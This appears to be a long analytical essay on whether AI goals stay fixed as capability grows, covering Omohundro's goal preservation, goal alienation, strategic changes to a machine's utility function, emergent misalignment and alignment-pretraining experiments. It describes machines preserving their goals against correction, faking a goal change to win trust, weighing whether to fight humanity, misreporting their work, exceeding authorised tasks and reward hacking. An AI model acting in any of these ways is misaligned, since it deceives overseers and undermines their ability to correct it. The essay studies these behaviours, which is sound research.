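There is some evidence that training can separate similar goals. A participant in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, published in 2023, on an agent that learned to play a video game. The coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted those games, but the agent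 learned none of them. The same participant notes that language models follow instructions in other languages even when developers trained them to do so only in English.

Byrnes doubts that this carries over to a powerful AGI. The agent in the game did not know it was in training, so it revealed its goal by acting on it. A machine that understood its situation could have any of the 1,000 goals and still give the right answers, because behaving well in training would let it pursue its goal later. No set of examples would then reveal its goal through its answers alone. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computing than honesty, since a deceiver must track both the truth and its story, but he thinks honesty's advantage might be tiny. He also says that counting arguments would be negligible evidence of doom if this kind of scheming could be ruled out on other grounds.

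The order in which a machine acquires values and abilities could therefore matter a great deal. Goertzel's thesis is about a machine that people teach while it is still less intelligent than they are. If it acquires its values before it can understand that it is in training, its behaviour will reveal many of its mistakes, and its teachers can correct them. This would help only if the machine kept those values as it became more capable.

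## Whether a machine's goals stay fixed as it grows more capable

Suppose a machine learns human values while it is still weaker than its teachers. If its goals never change after that, it will keep those values however powerful it becomes. But stable goals would also preserve mistakes. A machine that had learned to please its teachers, or to make Mickey Mouse shapes, would still want to do that once nobody could correct it. The weak-wiring claim and the hope that a good upbringing will last both depend on goals staying fixed. The weak-wiring claim does so because it assumes that a machine without moral norms among its final goals won't acquire them later. If goals do change, defenders of either view have to say where those goals are likely to end up.

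### Judging a new goal by the old one

The usual argument for stability comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software. A change that helps it learn faster will benefit it in every later game, but one that subtly alters its goals could do harm for just as long, by its present standards. The robot therefore has reason to be very careful. Omohundro also imagines an agent that loves books and meets a malicious arsonist, who suggests it should want to burn them. The agent refuses because it still loves books when it considers the suggestion. Häggström's paperclip maker turned down the goal of preserving ecosystems for the same reason.

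The argument depends on which goal the machine uses to judge the change. Suppose its goal is to make Mickey Mouse shapes, and it expects to make 100 if it keeps that goal. It considers switching to a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1,000, after which it would make no shapes. By its present goal, switching scores 0 and staying scores 100, so it stays. If it judged each future by the goal it would have at the time, switching would score 1,000 and it would switch. A machine that didn't realise the switch would affect its later behaviour would expect 100 shapes either way, and might switch by accident.

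Omohundro expects almost all advanced systems to protect their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He allows three exceptions. A machine might have a goal about its own goals, such as making the utility function stored inside it have the value zero. It might delete part of a very long utility function to save memory, if it expected never to need that part. The third exception, which matters much more, is that a machine might change its goals to influence other agents.

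### What the argument assumes

A machine can protect its goal only if it knows what the goal is. Omohundro accepts that builders may bury a machine's goals somewhere in a complicated algorithm. He expects the machine to spell them out, because its later versions will also make changes, and those changes can serve its present goals only if the goals are clear. But a machine with muddled goals would have to settle them before it could write them down. Suppose it has always tidied up wire and always helped people who asked, and has never had to choose between the two. It could write a utility function that favours either one, and either function would fit its past behaviour. It would then protect whichever it had written. Omohundro's argument is about what happens after that choice, which could itself decide whether the machine is moral.

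The machine must also predict what a successor more intelligent than itself will want. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, and a successor with the wrong goals would certainly be one to fear. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than generally assumed. Omohundro, by contrast, considers self-improvement almost impossible to stop. If developers gave a machine a revulsion against changing its own code, he expects it would build other programs to do the new calculations.

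A machine might also improve itself despite the danger to its goal. Suppose each upgrade doubles the number of shapes it can make and has a 90 per cent chance of leaving its goal intact, and that a successor with a different goal makes no shapes. Each upgrade then multiplies the expected number of shapes by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so a machine that cares only about shapes would knowingly accept the risk. After ten upgrades the expected number is about 357 times as high, but the chance that the goal has survived is only 35 per cent. So even a machine that judges every change by its present goal, as Omohundro describes, may well lose that goal.

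### Would the Mickey Mouse machine change its mind?

In their dialogue, Muehlhauser asked Goertzel whether a vastly intelligent machine with the Mickey Mouse goal would *decide* to change it. Muehlhauser thought this unlikely, for Omohundro's reasons. Goertzel wasn't confident about predicting anything so intelligent, and suspected that such a machine couldn't exist. He expected real machines, which lack the resources to run on explicit goals alone, to drift away from such a goal.

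These answers are compatible, since Muehlhauser's is about decisions and Goertzel's is about changes that nobody decides on. People who move abroad often lose their accent without choosing to. A machine could likewise reject every proposal to change its goal and still, over the years, develop habits that serve a different one. Muehlhauser's conclusion therefore also requires that the machine would notice the drift and correct it, while Goertzel has to explain why it wouldn't.

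Goertzel roughly described a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals in the light of experience. But he and Muehlhauser were discussing a machine that already has the Mickey Mouse goal. By Omohundro's argument, that machine would have little reason to revise the goal, even if allowed to. Goertzel had himself sketched GOLEM, a design for a superintelligent machine that might keep its initial goals through repeated changes to itself, though he didn't know whether anyone could ever build it.

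Goertzel also objected that Omohundro's argument relied on evolutionary ideas and would hold only if many distinct AIs competed for resources. Muehlhauser agreed that such competition was unlikely but had never thought the argument required it. Muehlhauser seems to be right about goal preservation, since that part of the argument needs only one machine comparing two futures. Omohundro does say that evolution and markets punish irrational behaviour, but he expects a self-improving machine to look for its own weaknesses before any rival finds them. Goertzel's other example is harder to answer. In what he calls a "mindplex", a network of minds less separate than human ones, it might not be clear whose present goals should be used to judge a proposed change.

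### Goals that outlive their purpose

Pei Wang describes a way drift could happen. His book *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which come from outside the system, from derived goals, which the system works out for itself. For example, the Mickey Mouse machine might believe that copper makes good shapes and derive the goal of collecting copper. In Wang's own AI system, NARS, a derived goal doesn't stay attached to the goal it came from, because remembering all these connections and consulting them every time would take too many resources. If the machine later discovered that carbon makes better shapes, it might go on collecting copper anyway.

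Wang calls this "goal alienation". It begins with what the psychologist Gordon Allport called "functional autonomy", in which something people first did as a means becomes an end in itself. People play games and listen to music for fun, whatever purposes these activities once served. NARS partly guards against alienation by scoring how desirable an event is according to all the goals it has considered, and pursuing only events with high scores. But Wang thinks no intelligent system can avoid alienation altogether. He says a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be as unintelligent as a conventional computer.

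Muehlhauser replied, in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), that a machine's instrumental goals would adapt but that it would have reason to preserve its final ones. This assumes that the machine can tell the two kinds apart. On Wang's account, collecting copper began as an instrumental goal, but the machine may no longer have any record of that. Muehlhauser could answer that a label giving each goal's purpose takes up very little memory. Checking whether every goal still served its purpose would take much more computation. A more capable machine could run more checks, but it would probably also have more goals, so it isn't obvious that alienation becomes rarer as machines improve.

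Alienation could even make a machine more moral. Suppose the Mickey Mouse machine keeps its promises because people then sell it copper. If it loses track of that reason, it might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, and keep one even when breaking it would let it make more shapes. But it could come to value hoarding copper or deceiving inspectors in the same way. Wang says intelligence is morally neutral and that the main way to control a machine's morality is to educate it properly, though he admits that even this can't guarantee safety. A reader of the dialogue objected that children routinely grow up to be awful people. Another replied that on average they grow up to be average people, and someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

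### Goertzel's value evolution thesis

Goertzel doesn't want values to stay fixed. In his IEET essay, he points out that a century or two ago most of the world would have put faith in God at the core of human values, and that "family values" may seem less central if people ever cure death and engineer their children. He imagines someone who upgrades their own brain in small steps, accepts only the changes that seem good, and lets close companions reverse any that go badly wrong. Each version would find the next one acceptable, but the last might seem outrageous or incomprehensible to the first.

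Goertzel's value evolution thesis applies this to an AGI that already has human values and improves itself just as carefully. Those values must include what he calls "substrate independence", the view that a mind's patterns matter more than the material it runs on. He predicts that the minds this AGI might become, and their probabilities, will closely resemble those for a population of people who share its values and improve themselves in the same way. He reasons that the people and the AGI would consider themselves basically the same and so make much the same changes.

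The obvious objection is that small differences between a person and a machine could grow until their descendants had nothing in common. Goertzel replies that small differences between people would grow too, so the possible results would vary enormously in both cases and the thesis could still be true. But this makes the thesis much less reassuring, because knowing that almost anything could become of either group doesn't help us predict whether the AGI will keep following human norms.

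A machine's values might also change much faster than people's do. Everitt and colleagues report Bostrom's argument that an AGI could think up to a million times as fast as a human, which would fit more than 2,700 years of thought into a day. Even if its values followed the path that human values would have taken, people alive today might have to live with norms that their own culture would not have reached for thousands of years. Goertzel accepts that present values will become obsolete. That is a reasonable attitude to some values, but it does not reassure anyone who wants a machine to keep refusing to kill. The thesis also does not help with a machine whose only initial goal is Mickey Mouse shapes.

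### When it pays to change a goal

In Omohundro's remaining exception, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, a machine deliberately changes its own goals. It might give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so leaves it worse off, and let its rivals know so that they are less likely to attack it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop this idea into an objection to one form of the orthogonality thesis.

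Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because this may make it easier to strike deals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has enough wire for 40 clips, and a supplier offers wire for another 60 if the machine later pays with wire for 30. If it honours the contract, it will make 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 clips. But once the new wire arrives, it could refuse to pay and make 100. A machine whose only goal is to make clips would do that, so the supplier refuses the deal and the machine makes only 40.

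Now suppose the machine first adds a penalty of 50 to its utility function for breaking a contract. After delivery, refusing to pay would score 100 − 50 = 50 and paying would score 70, so it would pay. A supplier that can see the new utility function therefore delivers the wire. Judged by its old goal, which was only to make clips, the machine should make the change, because it ends up with 70 clips instead of 40. It then values keeping contracts as an end in itself, although it acquired that value only to make more clips.

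The machine can't get the 70 clips by keeping its old goal and simply paying, because the supplier responds to the goal as well as to the behaviour, and won't deliver to a machine that will want to cheat. Miller and colleagues therefore expect a machine to change its goal mainly when it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

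The machine would do better still if it could pretend:

| What the machine does | What the supplier does | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Openly keeps its old goal | Refuses | 40 |
| Really comes to value contracts | Delivers | 70 |
| Pretends to, successfully | Delivers | 100 |
| Pretends to and gets caught | Refuses | 40 |

If the chance of getting caught is d, pretending is worth 100 − 60d clips on average. That is less than 70 only if d is more than 0.5, so this machine has a reason to change sincerely only if the supplier would catch more than half of all fakes. Reputation might keep it honest if it expected many more deals, but Miller and colleagues point out that a bad reputation does less harm to a machine that can rewrite its goals. After cheating one partner, it could win over the next by changing its utility function then.

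### Which form of the thesis this contradicts

Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which differ from Yudkowsky's. Their strong form is that *in any given environment*, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak form is that for more or less any such combination, there is *some* environment in which the two are compatible.

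The contract example contradicts the strong form. A machine too simple to understand the supplier's reasoning would keep clips as its only goal, while a more intelligent one would see the advantage of changing its goal and do so. In that environment, a machine's final goal depends on its intelligence. The weak form still holds, because the intelligent machine would have no reason to change its goal if it were alone on a planet full of wire. An early version of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, already made this distinction, though its title omitted the word "strong".

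The example barely weakens Bostrom's position, since he claims only that such combinations are possible in principle. It is stronger evidence against the prediction that real AGIs will have goals unrelated to their intelligence. It also shows that an AGI could acquire a norm it started without, contrary to the weak-wiring claim. However, Miller and colleagues insist that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI.

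### Which norms would pay

People also have a norm of keeping contracts, but a machine that adopts norms because they benefit it won't necessarily adopt people's other norms. Miller and colleagues give the example of a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell. A machine that was unable to lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so its silence would reveal that the castle was weak, and it would lose the castle half the time. A machine that everyone knew might lie would be raided every time. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, the honest machine loses 50 on average and the one that might lie loses only 10.

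Other useful changes to a machine's goals look even less like human morality. A machine that had to split $100 with someone might make itself hate receiving less than $80, so that the other side would settle for $20. If two such machines met, neither would get anything. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

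Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that comes to care about people. At first it wants only paperclips, but it worries that its programmers will switch it off, so it gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it also gives weight to the rest of humanity, because other people could switch it off too. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. This is the best argument that social pressure could produce human norms, and Omohundro's argument supports it, because a machine that acquires these norms while people still have power over it has reason to preserve them after that power is gone.

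The main difficulty is how firmly a machine would hold goals it adopted to satisfy a partner, since it has reason to change its goals as little as possible. In the contract example, any penalty above 30 clips is enough to satisfy the partner, but even a penalty of 50 wouldn't stop the machine from breaking a later contract for a gain of 1,000. People would have to insist on a penalty large enough to outweigh what the machine could gain by breaking a contract once it no longer needed them. They would also have to look for hidden ways the machine's old goal could be restored. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine might plant a virus near its code to restore the goal later, even though by then it would no longer want this.

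Later bargains could also remove a norm. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that ally and agree to value both products equally. A third machine, which values thumbtacks and places negative value on paperclips, then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they expect cooperation to produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser has accepted two changes, each an improvement by the goal it had at the time, and now places negative value on paperclips. A machine that gave some weight to human welfare could bargain that weight away by similar steps. It could prevent this by refusing any change that would be a loss by its earlier goals, but other agents might then trust it less.

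### People and other machines

Whether social pressure favours human norms depends mostly on who can affect the machine. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it has no reason to change its goals for anyone. If it has to deal with a few agents of comparable power, it will probably adopt whatever values make them treat it better. In an extreme case, Miller and colleagues imagine many equally advanced AGIs competing for scarce resources, with no agreement to limit the competition, so that any that falls slightly behind dies. Each one that gives more weight to influencing the others gains an advantage, so the survivors give up almost all their original goals. They might all end up with nearly the same utility function, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. Their shared values would be those that help machines survive among other machines, and would take people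 into account only if people could still offer something or do some harm.

There may be a long period before any machine is that powerful. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might defeat humanity but isn't confident of doing so has less motive to fight and more to cooperate. Its choice depends on how much it expects to gain from each. If cooperation is worth 70 paperclips, victory 1,000 and defeat nothing, the machine will fight when its chance of winning is above 7 per cent. If cooperation is worth 700, it will fight only when the chance is above 70 per cent. People can therefore make themselves safer by being valuable partners as well as hard to defeat.

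A machine could cooperate in this way for years without acquiring any human values, because obeying norms is enough. It has a reason to start valuing the norms only if people can tell whether it values them or merely obeys them. Other machines may be much better at telling. Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs could show each other their code, or let a program they all trust inspect it and report only their utility functions. Two machines could then make a binding agreement to divide the Earth's metal, and each could come to value keeping that agreement, while people who couldn't read the code would be left out of it.

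## What experiments on language models show

This debate has mostly been about imaginary machines, but language models are real, and people have, in a sense, taught them. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. After this pretraining, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which answers are better, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, examine its internal workings and retrain it.

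These experiments can hardly refute the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis. Even if every language model were kind, some other machine could still have making Mickey Mouse shapes as its only goal. The experiments bear much more on two steps from that thesis to the weak-wiring claim: that intelligence doesn't by itself make moral goals likely, and that people's training methods will usually fail to produce such goals.

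### Knowledge of norms

Researchers once expected that it would be hard even to teach a machine what human norms are, because there are so many and people rarely state them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of an AI that is told to make dinner, finds nothing in the fridge and cooks the family cat. Language models made this worry seem outdated, because they learned ordinary norms broadly from their training text without anyone listing them. Many people concluded that the problem of teaching machines human values was largely solved.

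One way to test this knowledge is to compare a model's moral judgements with people's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had a representative sample of 299 American adults rate the quality of moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without telling them which were which. The participants also had to identify which evaluations came from the model. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can produce moral judgements that people respect. But the raters see only the text, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model values the norms it explains.

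This knowledge still helps developers, because they can refer to honesty or cruelty in training without first defining them. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, whose defenders always expected an intelligent machine to understand people.

### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika and colleagues looked for something closer to values. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave each model two outcomes at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, a program chose the pairs that would be most informative.

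They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property law has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time, because Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. If a model answered haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

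The utilities predicted models' choices better as the models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples showed circular preferences. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as AIXI does. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60 per cent of the time.

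These findings support Taylor's expectation that more intelligent agents will have more consistent preferences. They are also evidence against the view that language models only repeat scraps of opinion. But consistency is compatible with almost any goal, and a utility function can describe a model's choices without being something the model pursues, just as one could describe the behaviour of a thermostat. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple formula could recover much of the ranking from the activity inside a model, so the ranking is less likely to be a product of the particular questions asked. However, the same activity might represent how good most people would consider each outcome, which a model could represent without being motivated by it.

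### How much depends on the question

People's stated preferences change with the wording of a question, and so do those of language models. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this, so they present each pair of options in both orders and combine the results. They also report that larger models are more consistent across variations of the same comparison.

Averaging the results from both orders can hide the problem, though. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 95 per cent of the time when it is option A, but only 45 per cent when it is option B. The average of 70 per cent looks like a mild but real preference for the parrot, yet it is only 20 percentage points from indifference, while changing the parrot's position shifted the result by 50. A very coherent set of averages can therefore come from answers that depend heavily on the order of the options, which is irrelevant to the choice.

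All the variations also require the model to choose between two worlds with a single letter, which few users ever ask for. A model could have a stable way of answering such questions that has little influence on what it does when it books a flight or repairs a program. The open questions are a partial check, and on them the largest models still departed from their supposed favourite in a substantial minority of cases.

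### Whether the preferences are human ones

The most widely alarming results concern exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved or lost in different countries and fitted a curve to the utilities. For N units of some good X, the curve is

U(N) = a × ln N + b

where a measures how much the number matters and b how much the model values that good to begin with. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's, so it apparently knows the norm of equal worth, and its choices imply something else.

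These figures can be misleading because a logarithmic curve can turn a slight preference into an enormous exchange rate. Suppose two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 0.23. If a is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth e^0.23, or about 1.3, lives in the other. If a is 0.1, it is worth e^2.3, or about 10. The bias is the same size in both cases, but in the second the number of deaths has little effect on the model's preferences. A ratio of ten to one could therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak response to the number of deaths, and either would be a fault in a system that allocates medicine.

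Other results look more human. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later, and GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On such a curve, a delay matters less the further away it is. If waiting ten months halves the value of a sum, waiting another ten might reduce it to a third of its original value, whereas steady discounting would reduce it to a quarter. A machine designed from first principles would have no obvious reason to discount this way, so the pattern probably comes from the human-written text the model was trained on.

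The results about power give some support to both sides. As models became more capable, they turned increasingly against outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, as one would hope of a machine that had absorbed human norms. Models of all sizes were moderately favourable to other kinds of power. But larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, would reverse, which fits Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems would want to preserve their goals. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show present models resisting changes to their values. A model may rank such a future low on a questionnaire without doing anything to prevent it.

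The models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable. This is evidence against the strongest reading of orthogonality, that the goals of real machines will have little or no connection to their intelligence, and Goertzel could cite it in support of his interdependency thesis. However, Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because developers train them on much the same text. If so, models trained on different text might converge on other values. To separate the effects of intelligence and training text, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

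Deliberate retraining also changed preferences. In one case study, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from American census data, then trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios outside the training examples. This is evidence that developers can influence what a model prefers, although the study again tested only choices in hypothetical scenarios.

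### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also make a model much worse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) gave a language model further training, called fine-tuning, on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the model gave bad answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, about power, harm and social issues. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

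Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules. A model with emergent misalignment can still refuse a direct harmful request while giving worse answers to broader questions, so it evidently hasn't lost its knowledge of the norms.

Other researchers have produced the effect by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. A single "rank-1 adapter" was enough to produce it, without full retraining. This is about the smallest change of its kind that anyone can make to a network. Much of a network consists of large grids of numbers. An unrestricted change to a grid with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns can alter all 16 million numbers independently. A rank-1 change has one number for each row and one for each column, and adds to each cell the product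 of its row's number and its column's number, so 8,000 numbers determine the whole change.

This result is the clearest experimental support for the idea behind orthogonality. Such a small change presumably leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, yet the model behaves differently. Evidently a well-behaved model can differ very little from a badly behaved one, which also suggests that the bad one isn't much harder to make. Anyone who hopes that understanding human norms will keep a machine well behaved has to explain why training on some faulty code was enough to change this model's behaviour.

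But optimists can point out that in these experiments, training on bad code led to other kinds of bad conduct too, as if the model had learned that they belong together. If a model's values were a list of unrelated items, the training should have damaged only the item about code. People make the same connection, since someone who secretly leaves security holes in a customer's program probably can't be trusted to give medical advice either. If bad conduct generalises in this way, good conduct might too, and developers wouldn't need an example for every situation. The telephone number analogy for human values, in which one wrong digit reaches a stranger, fits these results poorly.

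In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the damage spreads. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow set of bad examples, looking for a version of the model that learned the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one. There must be many possible networks that behave badly only on the narrow task, yet training favoured the broad change. This is another example of why counting possibilities is a poor guide to what training will produce.

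The damage was uneven, however. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the narrow training by looking at its internal activity on those questions beforehand. They also found that the training shifted this activity in similar ways for the training examples and for the unrelated test questions. The bad examples may push a model along a direction it already has, roughly from more to less trustworthy, with some subjects starting closer to the untrustworthy end. The evidence is only suggestive, since Zhang and colleagues describe some of the correlations as no more than potential signals.

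It is less clear that the retrained models have acquired malicious goals. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, including villains, and training on bad code may instead have taught it to write as one of them. The difference hardly matters to a user who follows the model's medical advice, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a more capable model would do over months of unsupervised work. A model imitating a villain might stop when the context changed, while one with a villain's final goals would look for opportunities to pursue them.

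### Changing what a model reads about AI

If models learn characters from text, then text about AI should affect how they behave when playing an AI. Much of that text is alarming, including films about murderous computers and research papers detailing how a machine might deceive its makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect by training language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data.

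Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained it on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion of higher quality. They trained one model on ordinary text, and for another they filtered out most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction passages, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly when a lot was at stake, and the other's showed AIs behaving well.

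The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them "misaligned". In one, an AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions, which they based on articles and similar sources. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no matching documents for them. The models chose the misaligned answer at the following rates before any training as assistants:

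| What the model read | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The most important result is in the last row, where adding a small number of encouraging stories reduced the misaligned choices by about four-fifths or more. The reduction held even for the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. Memorisation would otherwise be a serious worry, because there were over 2,800 encouraging documents on average for each article question. Removing the discussion of AI helped less, perhaps because a model that wasn't trained on text about such dilemmas has nothing to guide its choice. The encouraging documents often showed an AI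 considering the bad option and rejecting it.

Alarming stories had a weaker effect than the researchers' phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" might suggest. Given two answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned one 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs chose it 51 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so neither model leaned strongly towards misalignment overall. The extra stories did not change the results on the textbook questions.

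Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effects became smaller but didn't disappear. Under a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one first trained on encouraging stories. Oddly, the model first trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the one first trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

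The encouraging text also worked when it was added only in the final billion tokens of training. The finished assistant then made misaligned choices 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the text was included throughout. Adding the text lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results bear directly on the claim that an AGI will *by default* lack human norms. In this experiment, the default depended on what text the developers happened to include, and changing 1 per cent of that text had a dramatic effect. This supports the view that models can be taught norms, but gives less support to the view that norms come with the ability to use language. A model trained on billions of words of ordinary human writing was almost as likely to choose betrayal as loyalty.

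Tice and colleagues describe the questions as a measure of how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave, though, and a model could predict honest behaviour without being honest, just as a dishonest novelist can write an honest character. Small models also can't carry out a long deception, so the experiments couldn't test whether they would make the same choices given a real opportunity. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. Their assistant training dealt mostly with misuse by users, so companies' more extensive methods might have reduced the 34 per cent much further. Their most discouraging result is that encouraging text in pretraining didn't protect models against emergent misalignment after narrow training, so it didn't make their adherence to human norms any harder to undo.

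### What developers find in their newest models

Experiments on small models don't settle whether the tie between intelligence and values strengthens or weakens as models become more capable. AI companies test their most capable models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. If intelligence brought better values, each more capable model should behave better than the last. If it only made models better at acting on bad values, we might expect their behavior to stay the same or get worse. Recent results don't consistently show either pattern.

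OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seemed to be an improvement on the company's earlier model, Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) says that the company scrapped the October release of the intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns raised by its own researchers. OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex work with less human help. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking back.

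The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released to the public. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So over three versions, behaviour got worse and then partly recovered, presumably because of changes the developers made between versions.

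Alignment also varies among Anthropic's models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as the most capable Sonnet model and rates its alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnets. The *System Card* (2026) for the larger Claude Opus 5, released the following month, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic found that the more powerful Mythos 5 behaved roughly like the older Opus 4.8 in tests.

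An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, illustrates how a model can behave better than its predecessors and still pose more risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of its system card, quotes Anthropic as calling it the company's best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true if a newer model misbehaves less often but does more damage when it does. Suppose an older model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, with damage of 1 each time, and a newer one does so in one out of 10,000, with damage of 100. The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often, but its expected damage per task is ten times as high, at 0.01 against 0.001. A more powerful model may therefore need to follow human norms more reliably than a weaker one to be equally safe.

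Comparisons between companies suggest that training matters a great deal. The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates across 25 test scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
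| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All these models learned from huge amounts of human text, so that alone can't have produced the low rates. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, which would be a strange coincidence if developers' methods made no difference. The models also differ in size and ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, and a model that rarely cheats doesn't necessarily have a conscience. Still, these figures make it hard to believe that training methods can't influence conduct.

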